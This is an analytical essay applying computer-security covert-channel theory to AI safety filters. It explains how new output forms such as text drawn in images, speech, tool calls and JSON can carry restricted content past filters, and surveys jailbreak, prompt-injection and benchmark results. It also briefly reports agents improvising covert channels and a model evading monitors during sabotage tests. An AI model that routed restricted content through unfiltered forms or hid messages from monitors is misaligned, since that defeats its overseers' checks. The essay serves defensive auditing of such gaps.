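# New AI skills as unmonitored output channels: covert channel analysis of safety filters

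## Covert channels, confinement and the filters around AI models

A covert channel is a path that carries information in breach of a computer system's security policy. The idea dates from the early 1970s, when many customers shared one large machine and ran programs on it that other people had written. Over the next two decades, security engineers developed ways to find these channels, estimate how much information each could carry, and close or narrow them.

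Companies that offer AI models face a related problem. A provider's policy forbids its system from giving out restricted content, such as weapons instructions or someone's private data. To enforce the policy, the provider uses filters, which are separate models or programs that inspect the model's inputs or outputs and block what breaks the policy. Each filter can check only some kinds of output. When a model learns to produce a new kind, such as legible text inside a picture, it may be able to output restricted content in a form that no filter checks.

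### Lampson's confinement problem

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) imagined a customer who gives data to a service, a program that somebody else owns. The customer can already stop the service from accessing any other data on the machine, but the service may still do its job badly or pass the customer's data to its owner. If it does its job badly, the customer has the wrong answers as evidence, but a leak generally leaves no sign. Confinement means preventing that leak for any program, including one designed to leak.

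A dishonest service can leak a customer's data through its bill. The service has to charge for its work, and its owner has to get a copy of the charge, so the service can choose an amount that encodes something about the customer. If any of 1,024 amounts would look plausible, each bill can carry ten bits, enough to answer ten yes-or-no questions about the customer's data. Lampson thought that a strict format for bills would cut the leak to a few bits or tens of bits, and that eliminating it would take much more.

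The note gives other examples. The service can keep the data until its owner calls it, write the data to a file, or send a message. It can also use file locks. Many operating systems stop one program from writing a file while another reads it, so the service can signal by holding a file open or leaving it free. The owner's program then tries to open the same file and learns one bit from whether the attempt fails. A service can also vary its mix of computing and disk use, which changes the machine's speed in a pattern that another program can observe.

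Lampson sorted these paths into three kinds:

- Storage channels are things the operating system maintains, such as files and locks, that the service can write and an unconfined program can read.
- Legitimate channels are outputs that belong to the service's job, such as the bill.
- Covert channels are those "not intended for information transfer at all", such as the effect on the machine's speed.

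On this original definition, the bill is not a covert channel.

Lampson then looks for rules that would guarantee confinement, assuming that the service keeps no memory between calls. Total isolation, which bars a confined program from calling any other program, would be enough. He dismisses it as impractical because even an innocent-looking request to the operating system can leak information, as the file locks show. Transitivity is looser and lets a confined program call others if each is either trusted or also confined. Masking deals with the outputs that have to remain by letting the customer determine everything that goes into the legitimate and covert channels. The customer works out the bill, and the service accepts it or turns the job down, as was already the practice with industrial purchase orders. The operating system must then enforce the customer's choices, if necessary by slowing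 the service down or generating pointless disk traffic. A customer who finds this too inefficient can instead accept a limit on how much each channel carries.

All of this requires someone to list every channel and block each one, and Lampson doubted that any rigorous method would find them all in a system of even moderate complexity. In *A Comment on the Confinement Problem* (1975), Steven Lipner judged that designers could close the storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency, but that closing the covert channels, which work through time, would slow the machine unreasonably.

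### A definition that depends on policy

In 1983 the US Department of Defense issued the Orange Book, a set of criteria for rating the security of computer systems. It defines a covert channel as one that lets a process "transfer information in a manner that violates the system's security policy". The definition no longer depends on what the designer intended, and it now includes storage channels. In *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*, Gligor (1993) worked out the consequences of defining covert channels in terms of policy.

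Whether a signal is covert depends on the security policy. If the policy forbids all contact between a program with access to secrets and one without, a signal in either direction is covert. If the policy lets information flow to the program with access, only a signal in the other direction is covert. Whether a channel exists also depends on the system's design. For example, UNIX does not delete a directory that contains files. A program with access to secrets can therefore send a signal by putting a file in a particular directory or removing it. A program without access can read the signal by trying to delete the directory and checking for an error. A system that deletes directories along with their files does not have this channel.

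Gligor also argued that the concept of a covert channel does not apply where the policy is discretionary, meaning that owners decide who may see their files. A malicious program acting for the owner can then release the files through ordinary requests, so there is no point in looking for subtle paths. Covert channels matter under mandatory policies, which bind users regardless of their wishes. A provider's ban on weapons instructions is mandatory in this sense, since an ordinary user cannot waive it. Whether an AI assistant may forward a user's email is mostly up to the user, and a channel breaches no policy there until somebody writes down a rule.

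### What each layer of filtering reads

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the company released its GPT-6 Astra model, describes the usual layers of safeguards: refusals trained into the model, classifiers in the system around it, and offline detection of misuse. These layers take quite different inputs.

Refusal training makes the model itself decline forbidden requests. The model responds to the whole conversation, including pictures, so refusal training has no separate input. Developers test it with jailbreaks, which are prompts that people or other models write to get past the refusals. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests for cyberattack requests, Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

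A prompt check runs before the model answers. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes one that labels a request safe or unsafe from the user's input alone. Such a filter works the same way whether the answer is prose, an image, speech, a code file or a tool call, so a new output form does not disable it. However, it does not check the answer, so it can miss a harmful answer to a harmless-looking request.

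An output check examines what the model produced. The version in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) examines the answer together with the conversation that led to it, using a cascade in which a lighter classifier flags content for one that uses more computation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a similar two-stage check. A fast classifier decides whether the content touches on biological, chemical or cyber risk, and a slower reasoning model then places the flagged response in a taxonomy of threats and blocks the dangerous ones. A cascade saves computation, but if the first stage cannot read an output form, the content never reaches the better model behind it.

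Both systems also use classifiers that read the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while generating. In OpenAI's system, a suspicious pattern pauses the answer while the content is checked separately for harm. This layer depends less directly on the form of the output, but OpenAI has to train and tune it again for every model.

A model that produces pictures needs filters that can analyze pictures. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a check on the request, another on all text and images that go into the generator, and a third on the finished picture before the user sees it. OpenAI tested these checks together on prompts designed to produce forbidden images. With one of its two new image models, 77.0% of the prompts led to a safe picture, the filters blocked 21.9%, and 1.09% led to a forbidden picture that reached the user. So a provider can monitor a form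 of output other than prose, at least for the categories it thinks to test.

Agents, which call tools and change files instead of only answering, have an additional monitor. According to OpenAI, Astra's monitor checks the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts), its actions, and the conversation's inputs and outputs. It looks for unauthorised transfers of sensitive data, among other things. The monitor runs while the agent works, so harm can occur before it intervenes, and it does not cover every interface developers can use to reach the model.

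Later review examines records of past conversations. For its image product, OpenAI uses reasoning models and human reviewers to look for continuing patterns of misuse, and it suspends some accounts. Reviewers have more time and context than any live filter, but they see the content only after the system has released it.

### Where the analogy bends

In Lampson's scenario, a program leaks its caller's data to a third party. In content safety, the caller is the recipient, and the restricted material is often in the model's own weights, the numbers fixed by training. The model gives the answer through a declared output, the kind Lampson called legitimate. The channel is covert only to the filter, since the user can see the answer.

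Masking, the rule that lets the caller decide what enters each channel, gives no protection against a caller who wants the forbidden material. Transitivity carries over better. If the model can call a tool whose output reaches the user, that output needs a filter too.

The practical obstacles also differ. According to Millen's *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis*, an attacker using a classic covert channel has to plant a malicious program that finds the sensitive data, encodes it and leaks it over a long time to a cooperating program, without setting off an audit alarm. A user who asks a chatbot for something forbidden needs none of this.

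The analogy fits some AI leaks much better than others, and it helps to keep three situations apart.

| Case | Where the material sits | Who starts the leak | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking user | Mostly in the model's weights | The user | The same user |
| Planted instruction | In data the system can reach on someone's behalf | A third party who has put text in the model's way | The third party |
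| Unbidden leak | In data the model is working with | The model, on nobody's instruction | Another program or an outsider |

Jailbreak tests and what OpenAI calls direct prompt injection both concern the user making the request. In direct prompt injection, that user tries to override instructions that rank above their own.

The case closest to Lampson's confinement problem is the planted instruction, where a web page, a document or a tool's reply contains text that redirects an agent (indirect prompt injection). Metere (2026), in *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress*, treats this as a confinement problem for AI agents. Existing defences check where a message is going and whether it contains a recognisable secret, but a message can pass both checks and still carry stolen data. Metere concedes that an agent can always leak one bit by sending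 or not sending a message. The aim is to reduce the channel's capacity until stealing a key or a customer record at a useful rate is infeasible, and to measure the capacity that remains. Metere's threat model assumes that the attacker has already redirected the agent. In OpenAI's own tests, the rate of resistance to indirect injection rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with Astra, which still leaves about one failure in every 480 queries. An agent that handles thousands of documents therefore needs a second defence for when that resistance fails.

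A model can leak information without an attacker. OpenAI treats a model that acts without authorisation as a separate risk from a malicious user, and *Despite Instructions* (2026) reports that frontier agents improvise covert channels while they run. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) argues that a channel's small capacity is less reassuring when the sender is capable. In the earlier example of the bill, suppose the customer can check only that the amount is roughly right. An ordinary leaky program has no reason to pick out the most damaging fact about the customer, but a capable agent can identify it. If the sender and receiver share enough background knowledge, they can both work out which fact matters without exchanging a message, for instance whether the customer is likely to default on a loan. The bill then has to carry only the answer, which takes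 one bit.

Schroeder de Witt therefore argues that a limit on capacity supports a conclusion about harm only if the sender is not strategic, the two sides lack the shared knowledge to converge on a harmful fact, or the remaining capacity is too small to express that fact. This argument is conceptual and is not backed by an experiment. OpenAI saw no evidence that Astra, a current model, hides messages in its written reasoning, but the model could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when testers gave it sabotage tasks.

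### The dispute over the word "covert"

When a user asks a chatbot for forbidden content, there is a good case that "covert channel" is the wrong term for how it gets past the filter. Millen reserved the term for two parties who are forbidden to communicate at all but do so by affecting resources they share. Where the parties are allowed to communicate but a censor restricts the subject, Millen used the term "information hiding". A user and a chatbot are allowed to communicate, but if the chatbot draws forbidden text in a picture, often nothing is hidden either, because the text is legible and the filter just can't read it. A sceptic would call this a gap in filter coverage, recommend a better filter, and see no need for terms from 1970s computer security.

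The term "covert channel" does fit under the Orange Book definition, because the provider's policy forbids the transfer and the picture makes it anyway. But a definition that broad also covers many ordinary bugs, a problem security specialists encountered themselves. Gligor called it unresolved whether covert channels can be distinguished from flaws in how a system implements its policy, and accepted that under a policy-based definition they are such flaws, sometimes unavoidable ones. The guide took a practical approach, dividing channels into those that any system with shared hardware will have, those specific to one system's design, and those with no justification, which the designer should remove.

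An unwatched route is an output form that can carry restricted content to a reader while no filter can check it for that content. It is a gap in coverage whether or not we call it a covert channel, and the procedure from computer security is still useful for finding it. People tend to learn of a gap after something has come through it, whereas Lampson's approach starts by listing every channel, including outputs that nobody thinks of as messages. The next step is to estimate how much each channel can carry, since a picture that can hold a page of text deserves more attention than a status field with two values. For the higher ratings, the Orange Book also called for design and test documentation along with the analysis, which gave an outside evaluator a record of the known channels and the vendor's decision on each.

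Of these, measuring capacity transfers least evenly to AI models. Capacity is a fair guide to harm when a user asks for weapons instructions, because usable instructions run to many words and a channel that carries only a few bits per answer is of little use. But if a capable agent leaks information without being asked, a few bits may be more than enough to do harm.

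## How a new skill opens an unwatched route, and how to find it

An output form becomes an unwatched route when three conditions hold at the same time:

- The model can express restricted content legibly in that form.
- A receiver can recover the content by reading it, listening to it or running it through a program.
- No filter reads the form in a way that shows the content.

These conditions change for different reasons. When a model gains a skill, such as spelling words correctly inside a picture, it can express more in a type of output it could already produce. When a product team adds a tool or a display feature, someone may be able to recover content that used to stay inside the system. Ordinary product work can therefore open a route that stays unfiltered until someone builds a filter for it.

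A filter can also miss content in a file it receives in full. A nudity classifier processes every pixel of a picture, including those that form letters, but its score doesn't show whether the picture contains a written recipe.

### Incompetence as an accidental safeguard

For years, image generators drew letters badly. Providers that checked pictures for violence and sexual content had little reason to check them for written instructions, which would have been illegible. Nobody had designed or measured this protection, so nobody was responsible for noticing when generators became able to write legibly.

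OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes a new image generator that could reliably put text into pictures. OpenAI named text and instructional diagrams as a source of risk distinct from those of earlier models. It also decided that the launch did not require new tests under its Preparedness Framework, which it uses to check whether a model could contribute to severe harm.

Thirteen months later, the company released a generator that could draw dense text. According to OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, testers prompted the model for pictures, such as infographics, that might help a novice make dangerous substances. A bioweapons expert judged that a few of the results were accurate enough to help. OpenAI then wrote an image-specific version of its biological safety policy and now uses a reasoning model to apply it to everything that enters or leaves the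 generator.

OpenAI's image-specific policy came more than a year after the company had named the risk. This doesn't mean that dangerous material got out in the meantime. The 2025 generator may not have been accurate enough, and OpenAI was already running classifiers on prompts and pictures.

For its next image models, in September 2026, OpenAI adapted its language-model tests to pictures. It told each model to draw an image containing its working and a final answer, then graded the answer as it would a written one. Neither model crossed the threshold for high capability in biology or cybersecurity, but OpenAI kept the biological safeguards as a precaution. This kind of test measures whether a model can express the content in a given form, not whether a filter would catch it. OpenAI had not tested the April model for cybersecurity risk this way, reasoning that an image model cannot run code,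 but a person who sees code in an image can run it.

*UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of models that handle both text and images, includes a likely example of protection by incompetence. It scores a refusal as 0, a harmless output as 1, and harmful outputs as 2 or 3. On requests that combined a picture with text and called for a written answer, an open model named Show-o gave harmful answers 0.0% of the time. Its average score was 1.00, so it almost never refused. Its answers were most likely harmless because it could not do what the requests asked. GPT-5 also had a low rate of harmful answers on this task, 5.5%, but its average score was 0.42, so it must have refused most of the requests.

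The difference matters when a developer upgrades the model. Show-o's successor, Show-o2, gave harmful answers to 13.2% of the same requests, and on text-only requests the rate rose from 15.5% to 54.1%. Lee and colleagues suspect that part of the increase comes from Show-o2 being built on a different language model. They also found that models with better scores on a test of general understanding gave harmful text answers more often, though this correlation is based on only four models.

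### New forms, newly legible forms and new links

A launch that adds a new form of output, such as speech in GPT-4o, is hard to overlook and tends to prompt a review. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* lists the voice risks the company assessed, including unauthorised voice generation, identification of speakers and disallowed content. OpenAI concluded that the voice feature did not meaningfully increase the risks covered by its Preparedness Framework.

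Image generators have long produced text inside pictures, and that text has now become legible. The product still returns an image file and runs the same filters on it, so the safety team sees no change in the interface that would prompt another review. The improvement may also be gradual, with single words becoming readable in one release and whole paragraphs in a later one.

A new link between forms is even harder to spot, because each form may look the same as before. The thinking mode that OpenAI released with Images 2.0 lets the system search the web, reason about the results and put them into a picture. A filter that checks only the assistant's prose answer would miss anything that passes from the search to the picture. OpenAI covers this link by checking everything that enters the image generator. A provider that had built its filters around the forms, without considering what passes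 between them, would have had no check at that point.

### How far refusals carry over

A model that refuses a request won't write the answer in any form, but refusal training doesn't cover all of a model's skills. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) called this "mismatched generalization" in *Jailbroken*, and explained that a model learns its skills from a larger and more varied body of data than its refusals. They concluded that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

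Later work has measured how far refusals carry over to particular output forms. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, simulated tools from regulated fields such as medicine and finance. They looked for runs in which the model made a forbidden tool call and then refused the request in its final message. All six models did this at least occasionally. It still happened 219 times when the system prompt told the model to check that each action was authorised. These cases were uncommon, since the experiment's design included about 4,500 harmful requests with that prompt, but anyone who reviews only the final message would miss them.

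A more direct test of carry-over is to make the same request with and without tools. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models this way on 384 harmful requests. Of the requests each model refused in chat, the share that led to an unsafe tool call once tools were available ranged from 9.8% for Command R to 51.9% for Qwen3-14B. Larger models did not do consistently better. The comparison is not exact, because the tool versions of the requests named particular tools. The models are also well behind the current frontier.

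Gupta and colleagues then looked for an explanation in the models' internal activity, where earlier research had found a pattern associated with refusing. In four of the five models this pattern was weaker when tools were available, and in all five a weaker pattern predicted unsafe calls. Restoring the pattern to its strength in ordinary chat prevented between 13% and 90% of the unsafe calls, depending on the model, mostly because the model stopped calling tools at all. So a change of output form seems to weaken whatever produces a refusal, but that explains only part of the failure.

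There is similar evidence for images. In the tests by Lee and colleagues, GPT-5 produced harmful content in 26% to 35% of cases when the output was an image, depending on the task, and in 6% to 13% when it was text. The image and text tasks used different sets of scenarios, so some of the gap may come from the requests themselves.

So a developer can't assume that a refusal rate measured in prose applies to any other form of output. Refusals probably reduce how much restricted content reaches an unwatched route, but the developer has to measure the reduction for each form.

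### When a specification changes

Designers of secure operating systems had a related problem. A system's specification describes its operations and what each one returns. As with the UNIX directories, changing the specification can create or remove a covert channel even if the security policy stays the same.

In another of Gligor's examples, two programs can request and release segments of the same memory area while they run. One can signal to the other by taking segments or leaving them free. The designer can remove the channel by assigning all the segments in advance or by dividing the area by security level, but either change may slow the machine.

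An AI provider's policy likewise stays the same when its model learns to write inside pictures. When an operating system changes, a reviewer can find the engineer's edit, but a model can acquire a skill in training that no specification mentions. The image generator still takes the same requests and returns the same type of file, so the safety team has to discover the change by testing.

Even for conventional software, documents were a poor guide. Gligor reports an analysis of three internal variables in Secure Xenix, a version of UNIX. Analysts working from the reference manuals missed about half of the operations that affected one variable and a third of those that affected another. An automated analysis of the source code found the missed operations.

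### Tracing information through a program

Information-flow analysis, the oldest of the standard methods for finding covert channels, goes through a program statement by statement. If a statement copies $b$ into $a$, information flows from $b$ to $a$. Information can also flow indirectly. If a statement sets $w$ to one value when $v$ equals 5 and to another value when it doesn't, anyone who sees $w$ learns something about $v$, even though nothing copies $v$.

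The analyst gives each variable a security level and requires that information flow only to variables at the same level or higher. This produces a formula for each flow, which a theorem prover then tries to prove. Any formula it can't prove may point to a channel.

The method raises many false alarms because it ignores the conditions under which a flow can occur. In an analysis of SCOMP, a secure operating system, the tool could not prove 68 formulas, and only 14 of them corresponded to covert channels. Another tool flagged 117 flows in a program of about twenty lines, and only one was genuine. More refined versions of the method also consider what the code means, but applying one by hand to Secure Xenix took two years of a programmer's time.

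Information-flow analysis is of little use inside a language model. Nearly every number in the network can affect every word of the answer, so the analysis would flag everything. It is much more useful for the ordinary software around the model, where engineers can use it to check, for example, whether a search result can reach the image generator without passing through a filter.

### The shared resource matrix

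In 1983, Richard Kemmerer proposed a method that uses a table and does not need a security level for every variable. Each row is an operation a program can request, and each column is an attribute of something programs share, such as whether a file is locked. The analyst writes M in a cell if the operation can modify the attribute and R if it can read it.

The analyst next adds indirect reads. Suppose an operation reads $x$, and the system sets $x$ according to the value of $y$. Reading $x$ can then reveal something about $y$, so the operation also gets an R in the $y$ column. The analyst repeats this until there are no more Rs to add.

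A column with both an M and an R is a candidate. It matters if one program can modify the attribute, another can read it, and the policy does not allow information to pass from the one to the other. In Gligor's account of the method, Kemmerer sorts the candidates under four labels:

- L: the two programs already have a legal channel between them, so this one adds nothing.
- N: nobody could gain useful information from it.
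- S: the sender and the receiver are the same program.
- P: it is a potential channel.

A potential channel is real only if someone can describe a sequence of events that would use it. The sender must be able to set the attribute, the receiver must be able to detect the change, and the two need some way to coordinate. Many candidates fail this test. For example, the UNIX operations for reading and writing a file share one internal routine. Analyzing that routine turns up some flows that occur only during writing, so the read operation can never trigger them.

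### A worked matrix for an assistant

Suppose a developer builds an assistant that can output prose, images, speech, code files, tool calls and JSON records (a common format for passing labelled data between programs). The restricted content is written instructions for committing a crime. Each row of the table can be an output form, with columns for who writes it and who reads it in place of Kemmerer's M and R. Other columns record which filter inspects the form and what input that filter takes.

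The developer uses OpenAI's free moderation model. According to OpenAI, it accepts text and images but does not classify audio. It also checks for fewer categories of harm in images than in text. OpenAI lists harassment and hate, for instance, as text-only. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with a new multimodal moderation model* describes six categories that work on images, including violence, self-harm and sexual content. It introduced the "illicit" category, which covers instructions for wrongdoing, for text only.

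The assistant's other safeguards are invented for the example, but they are common types: a malware scanner for code files, a permission check for tool calls and a format check for JSON.

| Output form | Who writes it | Who reads it | Filter | What the filter takes in | Could it find written instructions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | The model | The user | Moderation model | The text | Yes |
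| Image | An image generator, at the model's request | The user | Moderation model | The picture, scored for six kinds of harm | EMPTY |
| Speech | The model, directly as audio | The user | EMPTY | EMPTY | EMPTY |
| Code file | The model | The user, or a computer that runs it | Malware scanner | Features of known malicious programs | EMPTY |
| Tool call | The model | The service it calls | Permission check | The tool's name and the destination | EMPTY |
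| JSON record | The model | The developer's program | Format check | Field names and data types | EMPTY |

Only the row for prose is complete. Speech has no filter. The other four forms each have a filter that works as intended but receives no input that would reveal written instructions. A developer who checked only whether every output had a filter would have found the gap in speech but missed the other four.

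If a developer sends the moderation model a picture without text, the model returns a score of 0 for the text-only categories. A picture the model cannot assess for instructions therefore gets the same score as one it has assessed and found harmless.

A provider needs to fill in the table's last column separately for each category of restricted content in its policy. For graphic violence, the image row would be complete. For private data, some of the flows would be legal, since the assistant may show users their own addresses but not anyone else's.

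The next step is to determine which empty cells represent real channels. A tester can do this without dangerous material by asking the assistant to produce something harmless of similar length and detail, such as a bread recipe with exact quantities, in each form. A second person who has not seen the recipe then tries to write it down from the output. For the assistant in this example, the results might be as follows.

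| Output form | Potential only, if | Real, if |
|---|---|---|
| Image | The lettering is too garbled to follow | The second person can copy out the recipe |
| Speech | The audio is a reading of prose that has already passed the moderation model | The model generates the audio directly |
| Code file | The file stays on a server and no user can open it or see its results | The user can download the file |
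| Tool call | The service stores the text where no user can see it | The service's reply or records appear on the user's screen |
| JSON record | The program discards every field that holds free text | The program displays such a field |

In the speech row, the potential channel is harmless because the voice reads out text that a filter has already approved. Reading the text aloud does not make it more dangerous, so filtering the transcript is enough for this purpose.

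Kemmerer's other labels also apply. A JSON field with only two possible values can't hold a set of instructions, so it gets an N for this kind of content. Notes the model writes for itself get an S, as long as nobody else can read them.

The step that adds indirect reads matters here because it reveals new links. Suppose the assistant can save events to a calendar that only the calendar service can read. The tool call is then a potential channel. If another team later adds a feature that displays the calendar to the user, the user becomes an indirect reader of whatever the model wrote in the tool call. The channel is now real, although the model, the tool and the permission check have not changed.

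The answer also depends on how finely the analyst divides the rows. Gligor gives an example in which an operation appears to alter a table of open files but changes only a counter inside it, in a way nobody could use to send a signal. When the analyst lists the counter separately, the false lead disappears. The JSON row would similarly benefit from a separate entry for each field, since a date and a free-text comment have very different uses.

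In a conventional system, a potential channel stays potential until someone changes the software, but an AI model's abilities can shift with every round of training. An entry such as "the lettering is too garbled to follow" describes one version of the model, so a tester has to check it again for the next.

### Noninterference

A matrix shows where a filter is missing. In 1982, Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined a stricter property that does not refer to particular channels. SRI, the research institute whose Computer Science Laboratory developed the theory, explains it in terms of security domains. One domain does not interfere with another if nothing the first does can influence what the second later sees.

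The formal version treats the system as a machine that receives a sequence of inputs from its users. Let $w$ be such a sequence, ending with a request from user $Y$, and let $Y(w)$ be the response that $Y$ receives. Let $w/X$ be the same sequence with everything from user $X$ deleted. Then $X$ does not interfere with $Y$ if, for every possible $w$,

$$Y(w) = Y(w/X).$$

The UNIX directory channel fails this test, because $Y$'s attempt to delete the directory gives an error only if $X$ has put a file in it. The two responses differ, so $X$ interferes with $Y$, and the analyst has found a channel without thinking of it in advance.

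Nobody can check every possible sequence of inputs, but Goguen and Meseguer proved a theorem that makes this unnecessary. Call two states of the machine equivalent for $Y$ if $Y$ would get the same responses in both, now and after any further inputs. Then it is enough to show that each action by $X$ leaves the machine in a state equivalent, for $Y$, to the one before. The method still requires a formal specification or source code, and Gligor thought applying it by hand to a large system might be impractical.

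An AI model that has learned restricted material does not satisfy the strict property, and it is hard to see how it could. To apply the definition, let $X$ be the source of the restricted documents in the training data and let $Y$ be the user. Deleting $X$'s inputs then means training another model without those documents. Every training document adjusts the model's weights, so the second model would answer many unrelated questions slightly differently. A different sentence in an answer about gardening would count as interference, even though nothing restricted had leaked.

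A model that knows the material may recognise a dangerous question and refuse it, while a model that lacks the material may give a vague or mistaken answer. The user sees a difference, so the refusal violates noninterference. Strict noninterference therefore rules out refusals that the provider's policy requires.

A weaker comparison is more useful. It uses two models that are as similar as possible, except that the developer of one removed the restricted material from its training data, while the other has its usual filters. Testers ask both models the same restricted questions and request answers in every output form. Experts then grade how much usable restricted content a receiver could recover. The result is the difference between the two models' grades, so differences in wording no longer count.

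Suppose the model without the material scores 10 out of 100 in both prose and pictures, from general knowledge and lucky guesses. If the filtered model scores 11 in prose and 40 in pictures, its filters are working for prose, but pictures are an unwatched route. Without the comparison, a grader might have counted those 10 points as a filter failure.

Any difference in general ability between the two models will also affect the scores in this comparison. The result covers only the questions the testers thought to ask. If the scores for a form don't differ, the reason may be that neither model can write legibly in it yet, in which case the old accidental safeguard is still in place. The bread-recipe test would show whether this is the reason.

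For an agent that handles private data, the original definition fits better, because the secret is an input that a tester can change. The tester can run the agent twice on the same task with two invented customer records and compare everything an outsider could observe. Even here, the two runs will rarely match perfectly, because an agent that does anything useful with a record will often behave differently when the record is different. Metere notes that sending a message or staying silent can itself carry one bit. The tester has to decide which differences the task justifies.

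### Channels that nobody lists

Both the matrix and the weaker comparison depend on a list of output forms, so neither can reveal a form missing from that list. Lampson had the same difficulty, and he doubted that any rigorous method would find every channel. He chose the six examples of leaks in his note to cover every possibility he could think of, and treated the list as sufficient for the sake of argument.

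Designers of systems for AI agents still concede that they cannot eliminate every covert channel. *AgenticOS* (2026) describes an operating system that prohibits agents from sending raw streams of data, and it lists several channels that remain. An agent could convey information through the timing of its requests, the length of its outputs, its choice among acceptable phrasings, or whether it uses an interface at all. The stated goal is to reduce such channels to a low capacity that people can model and monitor.

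Lampson's list described a machine that engineers had built and could take apart. Training can give an AI model an output form that no engineer planned, and that form will be missing from the matrix until someone happens to try it.

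## Text drawn inside images

Illegible lettering was still an accidental safeguard in 2022. The developers of Stable Diffusion, a widely used open model, said it could not produce legible text, and OpenAI's researchers reported similar trouble with DALL·E 2.

### Why the letters came out wrong

Liu, Garrette and colleagues (2022), in *Character-Aware Models Improve Visual Text Rendering*, traced much of the problem to how these models took in the prompt. A generator of that time had a text encoder, which turned the prompt into numbers, and an image model, which turned those numbers into a picture. Before the prompt reached the encoder, another program split it into pieces and replaced each piece with an ID number. A common word was often a single piece, so the encoder might receive one number for "coffee" and no information about its spelling. The image model then had to draw the word without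 being given its letters.

Liu and colleagues trained models to spell words from a text encoder's output alone. With the encoder from Google's Imagen generator, the models spelled 66% of the most common English words correctly. With a similar encoder that reads text byte by byte, they spelled 98% correctly. Models using the Imagen encoder did slightly better on somewhat rarer words, because its tokenizer splits those words into smaller pieces. Size also helped. PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters, spelled over 99% of English words correctly even though it doesn't read text byte by byte either, but it spelled only 63% correctly in Thai.

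The team then trained five image generators with different encoders, asked each for a sign with a given word on it, and read the signs with text-recognition software. On rare words, the generators that received information about individual characters beat competing systems by more than 30 percentage points.

Later generators seem to have learned to spell largely without character-level encoders. *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (Kumar, Dziedzic and colleagues, 2025) attributes the improvement in models such as Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX to the use of several text encoders, including T5, from the same family that did poorly in the 2022 spelling test. *When Scene Text Hijacks the Scene* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also points to larger image models, stronger language encoders and extra training on people's preferences. A safety team that waited for character-level encoders because of the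 2022 diagnosis would have been watching for the wrong change.

Commercial models quickly improved at drawing text. In December 2025, SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches new GPT Image 1.5 model optimized for image editing* described better text in both GPT Image 1.5 and Google's Nano Banana Pro, released a few weeks earlier. OpenAI's Images 2.0, released the following April, also improved at non-Latin scripts, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 is better at rendering non-Latin text*. A filter that reads text in images now has to read those scripts too.

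The source of the words has also changed. In the 2022 tests, the prompt contained the word that the model had to draw, so a user would have learned nothing from reading the image. The image generator that OpenAI released in March 2025 is part of the same model that writes ChatGPT's answers, and it can use that model's knowledge. A user can ask for an infographic on a subject and let the model write the text. The prompt may then contain only a topic, so a prompt check would not cover the information in the picture that is new to the user.

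### Why picture filters miss words

Developers trained most image filters on examples of nudity, violence and similar scenes. A classifier learns features that separate the forbidden examples from the harmless ones, such as bare skin or blood. If words don't help separate them, the training doesn't teach the classifier what the words mean. A picture of a panda holding a sign with a slur on it will score much like the same picture with a harmless sign.

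The other defences rest on the same assumption. Li and colleagues describe checks on the prompt, changes to the model and inspection of the finished image, all of which they say aim mostly to prevent unsafe pictures. They add that safety benchmarks for image models rarely test the text inside the picture. A provider could therefore score well on the standard tests even if its filter can't detect unsafe text in an image.

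Some filters can read a little text, though they weren't designed to. The filter included with Stable Diffusion relies on CLIP, a model that learned to match images with captions. Web images often contain words, and their captions often repeat them. Liu and colleagues looked at 100 images from a large public collection and found text in about 71. A model trained on such images and captions will probably learn to connect some written words with their meanings.

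### What ToxicBench measured

Kumar and colleagues tested how often filters detect offensive words in pictures. Their benchmark, ToxicBench, combines 218 prompt templates with 437 English slurs and other offensive words. The templates describe images such as a little panda holding a sign or a photographer in a printed T-shirt, with a gap for the word. The team trained a countermeasure on 337 of the words and tested it on the other 100 to check whether it worked on words not used in training.

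All five open models tested produced offensive text. Four of them, Stable Diffusion 3, DeepFloyd IF, FLUX and SDXL, are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture appears. The fifth, Infinity, is an autoregressive model, which predicts the picture in stages, starting with a coarse version and adding finer detail.

The team then ran three detectors on the pictures. The Multiheaded Detector and the Stable Diffusion filter were scene filters. The third detector used text-recognition software to extract the words and passed them to Detoxify, a classifier for toxic text. The table gives the share of pictures each detector flagged.

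| Model | Multiheaded Detector | Stable Diffusion filter | Text recognition plus Detoxify |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX | 16% | 46% | 91% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 14% | 33% | 76% |
| Infinity | 10% | 31% | 65% |
| DeepFloyd IF | 6% | 34% | 61% |
| SDXL | 7% | 27% | 50% |

For every model, the filter that read the text did far better than the filters that analysed the scene, and it did best on FLUX, whose lettering is the clearest. Clearer lettering therefore makes an image more useful to someone who wants the text, but also makes the text easier for software to recognise. Filtering is harder at an earlier stage, when a person can read the lettering but software often can't.

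The 50% figure for SDXL needs some care because some of the pictures the detector missed may have contained illegible lettering, and so no harmful text to catch. The table doesn't separate those pictures from the ones in which a person would have recognised the word.

The choice of words, by contrast, probably makes the 91% figure too optimistic for offensive language in general. The team began with a list of 2,954 slurs and kept only those that Detoxify scored above 0.9 for offensiveness, which removed about 85% of the list. Detoxify therefore recognises every word in the benchmark when it is given as plain text, so any failure must come from the drawing or the text recognition. This is a sensible way to isolate the effect of putting words in pictures.

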